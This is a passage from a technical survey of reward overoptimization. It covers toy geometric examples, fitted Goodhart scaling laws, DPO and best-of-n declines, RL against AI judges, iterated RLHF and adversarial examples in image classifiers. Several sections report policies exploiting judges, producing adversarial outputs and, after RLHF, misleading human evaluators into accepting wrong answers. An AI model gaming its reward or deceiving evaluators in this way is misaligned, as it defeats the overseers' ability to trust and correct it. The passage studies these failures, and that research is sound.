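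For example, imagine a robot that can spend up to eight hours a day on cleaning and repairs. The proxy gives it 2 points for an hour of cleaning and 1 for an hour of repairs, while the true value to its owner is 1 and 2. Starting from idle, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to add two hours of cleaning for every hour of repairs, which also raises the true value. The day is full after 5 hours 20 minutes of cleaning and 2 hours 40 minutes of repairs, when the true value is 10.7. From then on, the robot can only raise its score by replacing repairs with cleaning, and each hour it swaps lowers the true value by 1. It ends up cleaning for eight hours, with a proxy score of 16 and a true value of 8.

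The robot is still much better than an idle one, although a full day of repairs would have given its owner a true value of 16. If the owner had valued cleaning at 3 points an hour and repairs at 2, the same swap would have raised true value throughout. In general, true value can fall along a face only if the angle between proxy and goal is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the face. For the robot, these angles are 37 and 18 degrees. With the second set of values, the angle between proxy and goal is only 7 degrees.

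This account explains why the danger could grow with optimization strength. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proves that each new stretch of the path gains no more proxy score per unit of distance than the last, so the path bends further from the direction of the proxy. True value can start falling at any turn, and later turns are riskier, but it can also recover after a fall. The path ends when the policy is optimal for the proxy. More optimization then has no effect, so the loss is bounded in a fixed environment.

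### How often true value fell in random environments

The same paper tests how often such falls happen in small simulated environments. These were grids, grids with a cliff to avoid, branching trees, and environments where actions had random effects. Each environment had a randomly drawn true reward and ten proxies, made by blending that reward with a second random one in different proportions. An exact planning algorithm then found the policy for each proxy at a range of optimization strengths.

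Across 30,400 data points, true value rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. In the rest, it did not fall from a peak, however strong the optimization. Proxies closer to the goal tended to produce smaller falls that started later. The two ways of setting optimization strength gave similar results.

The 19.3% figure counts any fall from the peak, so it includes cases where the final policy was still much better than the starting one. The falls were also mostly small. In follow-up runs on random environments, the average fall was roughly 3% or less of the distance between the worst and best possible policies.

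A developer who knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and the goal can use the geometry to stop optimizing before true value falls. The paper's stopping rule prevented every fall in these experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It gives up reward because it stops as soon as true value would fall for at least one goal within that angle, even though true value would have kept rising for most of them.

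The experiments are good evidence that ordinary trade-offs are enough to make true value fall, since nobody built in a loophole and the agent could not tamper with its score. They are also evidence that true value does not have to fall. The 19.3% figure depends on the mixture of proxies tested, which ranged from very close to the goal to almost unrelated to it, so it is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

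Developers choose a real proxy because it works on ordinary behaviour, which should make falls rarer than with random blends. But its errors probably cluster in situations that the developers never considered or cannot observe, whereas random rewards spread errors more evenly, and this clustering should make falls more common. Random rewards are also unlikely to contain anything like the −10 loophole above, so the experiments provide little evidence about how deep a fall could be.

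The environments had at most a few hundred states, and the planner knew every action from the start, so strong optimization meant choosing better among known options. A more capable agent might also discover options that a weaker one would never find. In the experiments, adding states had no significant effect, and adding actions very slightly reduced the average fall. But the extra actions had random rewards, whereas an agent searching for a high score would look for the actions that the proxy overrates most.

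## Measured curves for language models trained on reward models

Unlike randomly drawn rewards, reward models are proxies that developers use in practice. Most measurements of how true value changes during optimization against a reward model build on the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

They had a language model with 1.2 billion parameters answer instructions of the kind that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, an early assistant. After training the proxies on the gold reward model's comparisons, they optimized the language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

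### The two fitted laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves roughly like a distance. If R is the gain in gold score since the start, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b are positive, and their values differ for each method and reward model. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trying out curves on their data, without deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n form using results with up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

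For best-of-n, R = a × d − b × d², which peaks at d = a/(2b) with a gain of a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. For example, if true value peaks at 20 draws, or about 2 nats, the formula predicts that it returns to its starting value at about 8.2 nats, which takes nearly 10,000 draws.

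For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain at distance d is a − b − b × log d. The gain therefore peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b × d, and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is e (about 2.72) times the peak distance. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run whose true value peaks after 1,000 steps would return to its starting value after about 2,700.

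Dividing each curve by its own peak removes a and b, which leaves one fixed shape for each method:

| Distance d, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% of peak | 85% of peak |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | −195% | 0% |
| 4 | 16 | −800% | −155% |

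Both laws rise and then fall without limit. That cannot hold indefinitely, because best-of-n can do no worse than always choosing the worst answer the model can write.

The reinforcement learning law also fails near the start, where its slope is infinite. Aouad and colleagues prove that if gold scores are normally distributed with a variance of 1, no policy can gain more than about 1.41 × d. The law's gain per unit of distance, a − b × log d, grows without limit as d shrinks, so the law exceeds this bound when d is small enough. Gao and colleagues knew of the infinite slope and tried to remove it by replacing log d with log (1 + d), but the new curve was substantially worse at predicting results beyond the data used to fit it.

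These smooth curves are averages over many questions, and a single question can behave differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 chose "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose a definition of a pothole, which scored 0.55. The gold score fell and then recovered, but the gold model was wrong to score the pothole above the sponge, which is the correct answer.

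### What the two constants might mean

Gao and colleagues interpret a as reflecting regressional Goodhart and b as reflecting extremal Goodhart. The proxy score rose roughly linearly with d, so if the proxy's only error were independent normal noise, true value would also rise linearly, but less steeply. They take a to be the slope of that line, and the proxy's slope minus a to be the amount of regressional error.

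Extremal error could arise, for example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data. The reward model would learn that longer is always better, and optimization would push length past the point where that is true.

For best-of-n, this splits the gap into two parts. If the proxy score rises by s for each unit of d, the gap is (s − a) × d, from regressional error, plus b × d², from extremal error. Only the extremal term can make true value fall. With s = 1, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, true value peaks at d = 2, where regressional error contributes 0.4 to the gap and extremal error contributes 0.8. At d = 4, where true value is back at its starting level, they contribute 0.8 and 3.2.

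This reading is plausible, but the experiment does not test it because it does not vary noise and range separately. True value can also rise and then fall when noise is heavy-tailed or is largest for the worst answers. The straight line for the proxy score is also approximate, since a linear fit to the best-of-n proxy scores did not work well. The smooth decline in b with larger reward models does fit the idea that b measures how badly a reward model handles unfamiliar answers.

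Neither constant accounts for a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the laws may break down once models can.

### The KL penalty

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that subtracting a KL penalty from the reward keeps the policy close to the answers the reward model was trained on. One might therefore hope that the penalty would raise the peak true value.

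Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, with penalties of various strengths on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The penalty affected the gold score, which represents true value, only as early stopping would. With a strong penalty, the policy settled at a small KL divergence and had about the same gold score as an unpenalized policy at that divergence. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without measurably raising the gold score, so it widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues turned it off in their other experiments.

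PPO itself discourages each update from moving far from the most recent policy. This seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on the distance from the starting policy, and Gao and colleagues did not know why.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that when PPO optimized an ordinary reward model, the policy with a KL penalty did much better against human-written answers than the policy without one. Contradicting Gao and colleagues' result on the penalty would take a comparison at equal KL divergence, and this one compares two finished policies. The unpenalized policy may have run far past its turning point, in which case stopping it early might have worked just as well. The study also trained a pessimistic reward model, meant to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. With that model, the penalty was unnecessary and seemed to rule out some good policies.

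The early-stopping result is only partly reassuring about strong optimizers. A penalty can keep a policy from going far past the turning point, but only if the developer knows roughly where that point is, and the developer can't find it from the proxy score.

### Methods without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether true value still rises and then falls without one.

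These methods rely on a result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The best policy under a penalty of size β is an exponentially tilted one, with λ equal to 1/β. It follows that an answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a constant. A developer can therefore treat the policy as its own reward model and train it on pairs of answers to make this implied reward higher for the answer people preferred. The best-known version is direct preference optimization (DPO). A variant, IPO, aims for a fixed margin between the implied rewards of the two answers, while DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin widens.

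Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, each with seven values of the penalty strength β. They measured true value by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. With all three methods, weakening the penalty increased the KL divergence, and the summaries improved up to a point and then got worse. The runs with the weakest penalties typically did best after a quarter of a pass through the data and then declined. IPO was less prone to this, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

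The reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The results therefore support the claim that win rates rise and then fall, but they don't show which law describes the curve. Neither law can hold far past the peak, because win rates cannot fall below zero.

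The fall in true value is surprising because the policy trains on a fixed set of answer pairs and never searches for answers that a separate reward model overrates. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to the training objective, which leaves the policy underconstrained. The objective depends on the relative likelihood of the two answers in a pair, so it can improve while both become less likely, and on average both do. The lost probability has to go to answers that nobody compared. Some of this shift accompanied better summaries, but after a certain point the summaries got worse.

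In the same study, how accurately the implied reward ranked pairs of answers barely predicted how good the resulting policy was, so ranking accuracy is a poor way to detect the problem. Correcting for the models' tendency to write increasingly long summaries did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so the models were exploiting more than length. *RePO* (2025) found a similar hump with a related method on two newer models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It varied how strictly the method filtered its training pairs, and moderate filtering worked best.

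### Best-of-n on problems with a known answer

Mathematics problems don't require a gold model, since an answer is either correct or not. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, write up to 512 answers to each problem and used a reward model to choose among them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. It fell from a peak of 11.5% to 8.5% on a harder set of mathematics problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning questions.

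The reward model tended to favour long answers that looked careful. For one laundry problem, the top-scoring answer out of 1,000 was a detailed step-by-step solution that halved the wrong person's load. For another, a short correct answer ranked 976th.

The decline does not always occur. Gui and colleagues found no clear decline on mathematics problems when they gave their reward model both the question and the answer. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. As the number of answers drawn grew, accuracy sometimes rose, sometimes levelled off and sometimes fell.

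Their explanation is that best-of-n is a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores. The highest of n scores is then about the group's mean plus its standard deviation times √(2 log n). If correct answers have the higher mean, they win at first. But if wrong answers vary more, their top score climbs faster, and it catches up at about

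n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

This happens at about 90 draws if the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by a third, but at about 66 million if the standard deviations differ by only a sixth. A small difference in spread therefore determines whether an experiment with a few hundred draws shows a fall. With the real reward models, correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so the conditions for an eventual fall were common.

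The formula assumes normal distributions and gives the point where the two top scores cross, which may not be exactly where accuracy peaks. It suggests why one reward model can look safe and another harmful on the same problems. It also implies that the danger comes from the wrong answers with the highest scores, which an average over all answers does not reveal.

Changing the selection rule can reduce the decline. Yu and colleagues penalized the scores of answers unlike those the model usually writes. Accuracy on GSM8K then peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 draws, but accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard fell 7.5 points from its peak. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that a rule limiting how far selection can favour unlikely answers keeps its win rate from falling as n grows, provided that the reward model ranks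 most pairs of typical answers correctly.

### Reinforcement learning against an AI judge

Reinforcement learning is the more relevant test for strong optimizers because it can move a policy much further than drawing more answers can. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran it with a type of proxy now common for open-ended tasks. Each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of criteria such as "uses clear language". A cheap AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

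They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on medical and science prompts. Every 20 steps, they tested it on questions from a different benchmark and had two judges grade its answers. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, also supplied the training reward. The other, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is a stronger and much more expensive model. Its score served as the true value and was never used in training.

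On the medical questions, the training judge's and the stronger judge's scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. With the same training method and number of steps, the stronger judge's score fell from its peak by about a tenth on the medical questions and almost a third on the science questions.

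Yang and colleagues argue that a judge with a fixed bias would shift a curve up or down but could not make one curve fall while the other rises. This is sound, but they concede that it does not rule out a stronger judge whose errors change as the policy changes. The answers themselves are some evidence that the fall is real, since late in training they had become uniform and template-like, as one would expect from a policy that had found easy ways to satisfy generic criteria. Ignoring a random half of each rubric's criteria at every step reduced the fall on the science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4.

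### Tests with human raters

In all of these studies except those with checkable answers, one model judges another model's output. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all work on overoptimization does this, partly because human ratings arrive too slowly to follow a training run. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) reproduced overoptimization with simulated human raters, but the best training settings differed from those for real human feedback.

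The clearest curve from human raters comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which predates the work of Gao and colleagues. The researchers trained summarization policies using PPO with different KL penalties, then asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. More optimization made them worse, although the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

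The same paper shows how much can be gained before that point. Labellers preferred the summaries of its 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on human feedback, to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human examples. Using best-of-n to optimize ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary, made quality peak sooner and at a much lower level than optimizing the learned reward models did.

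Labellers can also be fooled, and a curve based on their ratings would miss that. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment in which correctness was known separately from human approval, the quantity that a gold reward model imitates. Training on human feedback raised evaluators' approval by 9.4 percentage points on question answering and 14.3 on programming, but the answers were barely more correct. Evaluators also made more mistakes after the model was trained, and in particular accepted more wrong answers. The experiment compares a model only before and after training, so it does not trace a curve or locate a turning point.

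## Whether better reward models keep pace with stronger optimization

Developers can train a larger reward model or collect more comparisons, and both usually raise the KL divergence at which true value peaks. But optimization also gets stronger as policies improve and training runs get longer. If the KL divergence at the peak rises faster than the KL divergence that training reaches, overoptimization is mostly a matter of how much developers spend on reward models. If it rises more slowly, proxies that work today will eventually fail, as the argument for catastrophe assumes.

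### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Gao and colleagues trained reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the same 90,000 comparisons. The constants in their fitted laws changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, a stayed the same, while b, which controls the decline, fell by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in size.

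In an invented example, a is 1 and a reward model 100 times larger lowers b from 0.5 to 0.4. The turning point moves from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5, or from 7.4 to 20 nats, and the peak gain rises by about a third. But distance grows roughly in proportion to training steps, so the developer can train for only about 65% longer before true value starts to fall. The trend can't continue forever, because b would eventually reach zero and true value would never fall.

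Training on more comparisons also raised true value and reduced overoptimization, although the constants followed no clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger models did not need many fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, but Gao and colleagues mention that some of their other internal results contradicted this. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference, so the reward models were limited by the amount of data rather than by training time.

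*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) later used far more data, training reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, with votes as preferences. On tests with planted flaws, such as factual errors or off-topic answers, the models' prediction loss fell as a power law as the data grew, but tests of subjective preference showed no such trend. The flaw tests are more relevant to overoptimization, because optimization tends to find the flaws that a reward model misses. However, they used fixed sets of answers that had not been optimized against the reward model being tested.

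Data quality also matters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on most of the popular public preference datasets, separately and combined, and none of these models beat those trained on the paper's own curated mixture.

### How much true value the data can support

The theorem by Aouad and colleagues on how far true value can rise also gives a scaling law for the number of comparisons, which Gao's experiments had left open. Up to a constant factor, the best achievable gain in true value is

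√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, so for each extra nat of KL divergence to be useful, a developer needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Ten extra nats take about 22,000 times as many.

They tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt. They then scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average true value that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192.

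For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all proxy sizes, the √(log M) curve explained 97.0% to 99.2% with noiseless labels and 94.7% to 96.3% with noisy ones. Exponential tilting gave nearly the same results as best-of-n.

If the law holds, returns to data diminish severely. Once data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires quadrupling the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a developer with 10^3 comparisons would need 10^12, which is more than 100 from every person alive.

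This calculation depends heavily on the exact form, which the experiment does not establish. If the gain were proportional to log M, doubling it would take 10^6 comparisons instead of 10^12. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well. It explained 99.0% of the variation with noiseless labels, and with noisy labels it explained slightly more than √(log M) did. The two forms are hard to tell apart because log M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and each fitted curve had an adjustable starting height. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but by small margins.

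Gains from best-of-n grow slowly partly for reasons unrelated to the proxy. If true values are normally distributed, even a developer who could see every answer's true value would have to quadruple log n to double the gain.

The law describes a plateau in the best achievable gain, so it does not rule out a policy going past its turning point and losing everything it gained. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with log M, because a larger budget risks overoptimization.

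The theory assumes that comparisons give no information about other answers, so taken literally it predicts no gain on prompts the proxies had not seen. The experiment tested the proxies on such prompts and still measured gains, which came from generalization. So √(log M) may describe how generalization improved with data in this setup, but the theorem does not explain why. A reward model that generalized better could exceed the limit.

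### Stronger policies

Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimizing both against the same reward model of 12 million parameters. Contrary to what one would expect, the larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster. True reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher true reward. A reward model with 3 billion parameters gave similar results. The findings are encouraging, but they cover only two policy sizes, and both policies are very weak by current standards.

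Newer measurements suggest that a stronger policy's mistakes are harder for a judge to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. One judge with 72 billion parameters rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models made surface errors such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Nobody had optimized these solutions against the judge, so it misses such errors even before any training against it starts.

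A stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, which partly compensates for the judge catching a smaller share of them. If the weaker model gets 60 of 100 answers wrong and the stronger one gets 20 wrong, then at those rejection rates the judge accepts about 19 wrong answers from the weaker model and 17 from the stronger one. A user is no worse off with the stronger model, but the judge is nearly useless as a training signal because it approves almost everything the stronger model writes.

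Stronger models are better judges on average. In the same study, accuracy at judging rose almost in a straight line with a model's own ability to solve the problems. On hard mathematics problems, however, it levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern on frontier mathematics. Errors by Claude Sonnet 4 were easier to catch than errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the stronger models' errors.

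Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used reinforcement learning to test whether a judge's own quality matters more than its lead over the policy. Two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, learned grade-school mathematics while being rewarded by judges that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table gives, for some of the judges, the share of the smaller policy's wrong answers that each accepted.

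| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | After 100 to 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges held up much better, but judges of about the same size from different families differed widely. How much larger the judge was than the policy seemed to matter less. The 3-billion judge had 6.3 times as many parameters as the smaller policy, and the 7-billion judge had 4.9 times as many as the larger one. Yet the smaller policy took about 26 steps to get its judge to accept half of the wrong answers it had initially rejected, while the larger policy took about 90. If the judge's quality matters more than its relative size, judges would become harder to fool as developers scale them and policies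 together. But with only 12 pairs of judge and policy, Wang could not formally separate the effects of quality and relative size, and both policies were weak.

The gap does not have to grow during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters against a frozen judge that estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The judge had been calibrated on answers from four other models, so that its probabilities matched how often answers were actually correct. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap stayed flat. Each run lasted only 25,600 answers, so a longer run or a stronger policy might still have exposed a weakness in the judge.

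### Accurate judges that make poor rewards

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal loss on a fixed test would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and training data, and they found weak evidence for this. If they are right, developers could track progress in robustness by measuring each new reward model's loss on the same set of comparisons.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a case where accuracy on a fixed test was a misleading guide to which reward models train better policies. They trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare short stories, used the judges to train policies, and measured true value with a gold judge of 32 billion parameters. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on the test at every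 size, but the direct ones trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons.

Training raised the accuracy of one reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters from 60% to 83%. The policy that learned from the trained judge peaked at a rating of 803, on a scale like that used in chess, then fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy that learned from the original judge was at 542. Larger direct judges did help, and kept improving a policy of 4 billion parameters even when they were bigger than the policy. The reasoning and direct judges also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference in results. A smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

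*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies trained with reasoning judges scored much higher with a gold-standard judge than policies trained with non-reasoning judges. But they scored well by learning to produce adversarial outputs, which also worked on a common benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Because the policies could exploit the gold-standard judge too, its rising scores were weak evidence that they had improved.

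### Fresh feedback during training

In the experiments so far, the judge or reward model stayed fixed while the policy moved away from its starting point. Developers can instead collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and carry on. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning law. If a run covers a distance d in k equal rounds, each round gains (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)), and all the rounds together gain

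d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

This is b × d × log k more than the gain from a single round. At a single round's turning point, the gain is b × d, so covering the same distance in four rounds would raise it by about 139%.

The estimate generously assumes that a and b are the same in every round and that the distances add up. Every round could then repeat the gain of the first, so ten rounds would push the turning point ten times as far and make the peak gain ten times as large. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to hold only up to some number of rounds, because their law breaks down at very short distances.

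Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gap narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the true score collapsed below zero beyond about 200 nats, while in the fourth it stayed positive. But the improvements flattened after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained.

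The most reliable method pooled the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from its original state each round, so the distances do not add up as the estimate assumes. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover if they had overoptimized early. The results support the claim that fresh feedback moves the turning point outwards, but not that each round helps as much as the first. The models were also very small, and part of the benefit came from having more data.

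In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues updated the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and 100 small variants of the reward model predicted which answer in each pair people would prefer. The algorithm requested a label for the pair on which the variants disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a conventional method using 200,000. They project that their method with a million labels would match the conventional one with a billion, but this comes from extending fitted curves far past the data. A model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced human raters in both training and the final evaluation.

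In the same experiments, earlier algorithms that updated continuously got sharply worse after a certain amount of training, even with fresh feedback. Adding a small positive constant to every training signal fixed this, which suggests that some of these collapses come from the training algorithm rather than a flawed reward model.

The theorem of Aouad and colleagues does not cover adaptive feedback, because it assumes that developers choose all the comparisons before seeing any results. Choosing adaptively can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. For example, comparing every pair among 1,001 answers takes about 500,000 comparisons, while a knockout tournament finds the best answer with 1,000, and the saving grows with the number of answers. Both methods find the same answer, however. Adaptive feedback can therefore bring a developer much closer to the limit on true value, but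 raising the limit requires the policy to learn from the comparisons how to write better answers than those it started with.

An evaluator can also adapt without human labels. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) trained policies with an evaluator that updates on the policy's latest answers. With GPT-4.1 as the final judge, the resulting policy beat one trained with fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model by 3.4 to 13.0 points on four benchmarks of open-ended tasks. However, GPT-4.1 is also a language model, so this comparison could miss any weakness it shares with the evaluator used in training.

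### Tasks with a checkable answer

Developers need no reward model when a computer can check the answer. Wang repeated the mathematics training but rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval. After 150 steps, the larger policy's accuracy on new problems had risen by 5.4 percentage points. With judges as the reward, no policy's average gain exceeded 3.7 points at any stage, and the larger policy's accuracy fell from 61% to 43% with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain even when rewarded for correct answers, so its failure to improve was not specific to the judges.

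Much of mathematics and programming can be checked, though a program's tests are themselves a proxy that an agent can game. Advice, persuasion and long-term plans have no set of correct answers to check against, and the argument for catastrophe is largely about systems that do this kind of work.

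## Gradient search against image classifiers

Image classifiers allow a much stronger search than best-of-n. A classifier is a neural network that scores an image for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck", and converts the scores into probabilities, usually called its confidence. Suppose someone wants a picture of an ostrich and searches for the image with the highest ostrich confidence. The confidence is the proxy, and the true value is whether the picture shows an ostrich. Anyone can judge that by looking, so failures are easy to see.

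### How the search works

An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, is a list of 3,072 numbers, with three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. A researcher keeps the trained network fixed and calculates how much the class score would rise or fall if each number increased slightly. The researcher then moves every number a small step in the direction that raises the score, recalculates and repeats. Each step moves all 3,072 numbers in a useful direction, whereas a random draw in best-of-n gives no information about where to look next.

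Most studies start from a real photograph and limit how much the search can change it. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8 levels either way, which is hard to notice. If a step takes a value past the limit, the search sets it back to the limit. Optimization strength can therefore be measured by the number of steps (including restarts from other random points) and by the size of the allowed change.

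In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried on every network. For example, they got AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich", with changes that averaged 0.65% of the colour range. These altered images are called adversarial examples. Random noise does much less damage. When the researchers added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, accuracy was still 51%, but adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced it to zero.

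Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute adversarial examples to the networks' linear behaviour, which lets many tiny changes add up. Suppose that, near some photograph, a class's score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and that each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Moving every number by 0.03 in whichever direction raises the score adds 3,072 × 0.03 × 0.1, or about 9.2. Because classifiers convert scores to probabilities exponentially, this multiplies the odds of the class by about 10,000. Moving each number by 0.03 in a random direction would typically change the score by only about 0.17, because most of the effects cancel.

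Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as pockets that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. A proxy could therefore do well in a best-of-n test with large n and still fail within a few gradient steps.

### Searching from noise

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images without starting from a real photograph or having to stay close to one. Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates images at random and keeps the highest-scoring one for each class. In fewer than 50 generations, it found images that looked like static but that a network trained on handwritten digits classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

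High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. When mutations changed pixels independently, the median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although confidence passed 99% for 45 classes. When mutations changed a small program that draws regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Gradient search also reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognizable images. The score depended on the type of search as well as its length.

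In these experiments, the proxy rose almost to its maximum while true value barely moved from zero. The search did no harm, because the noise it started from was already worthless. Some images shared features with their class, such as the orange of a starfish against the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, and an image can have those without looking like the object.

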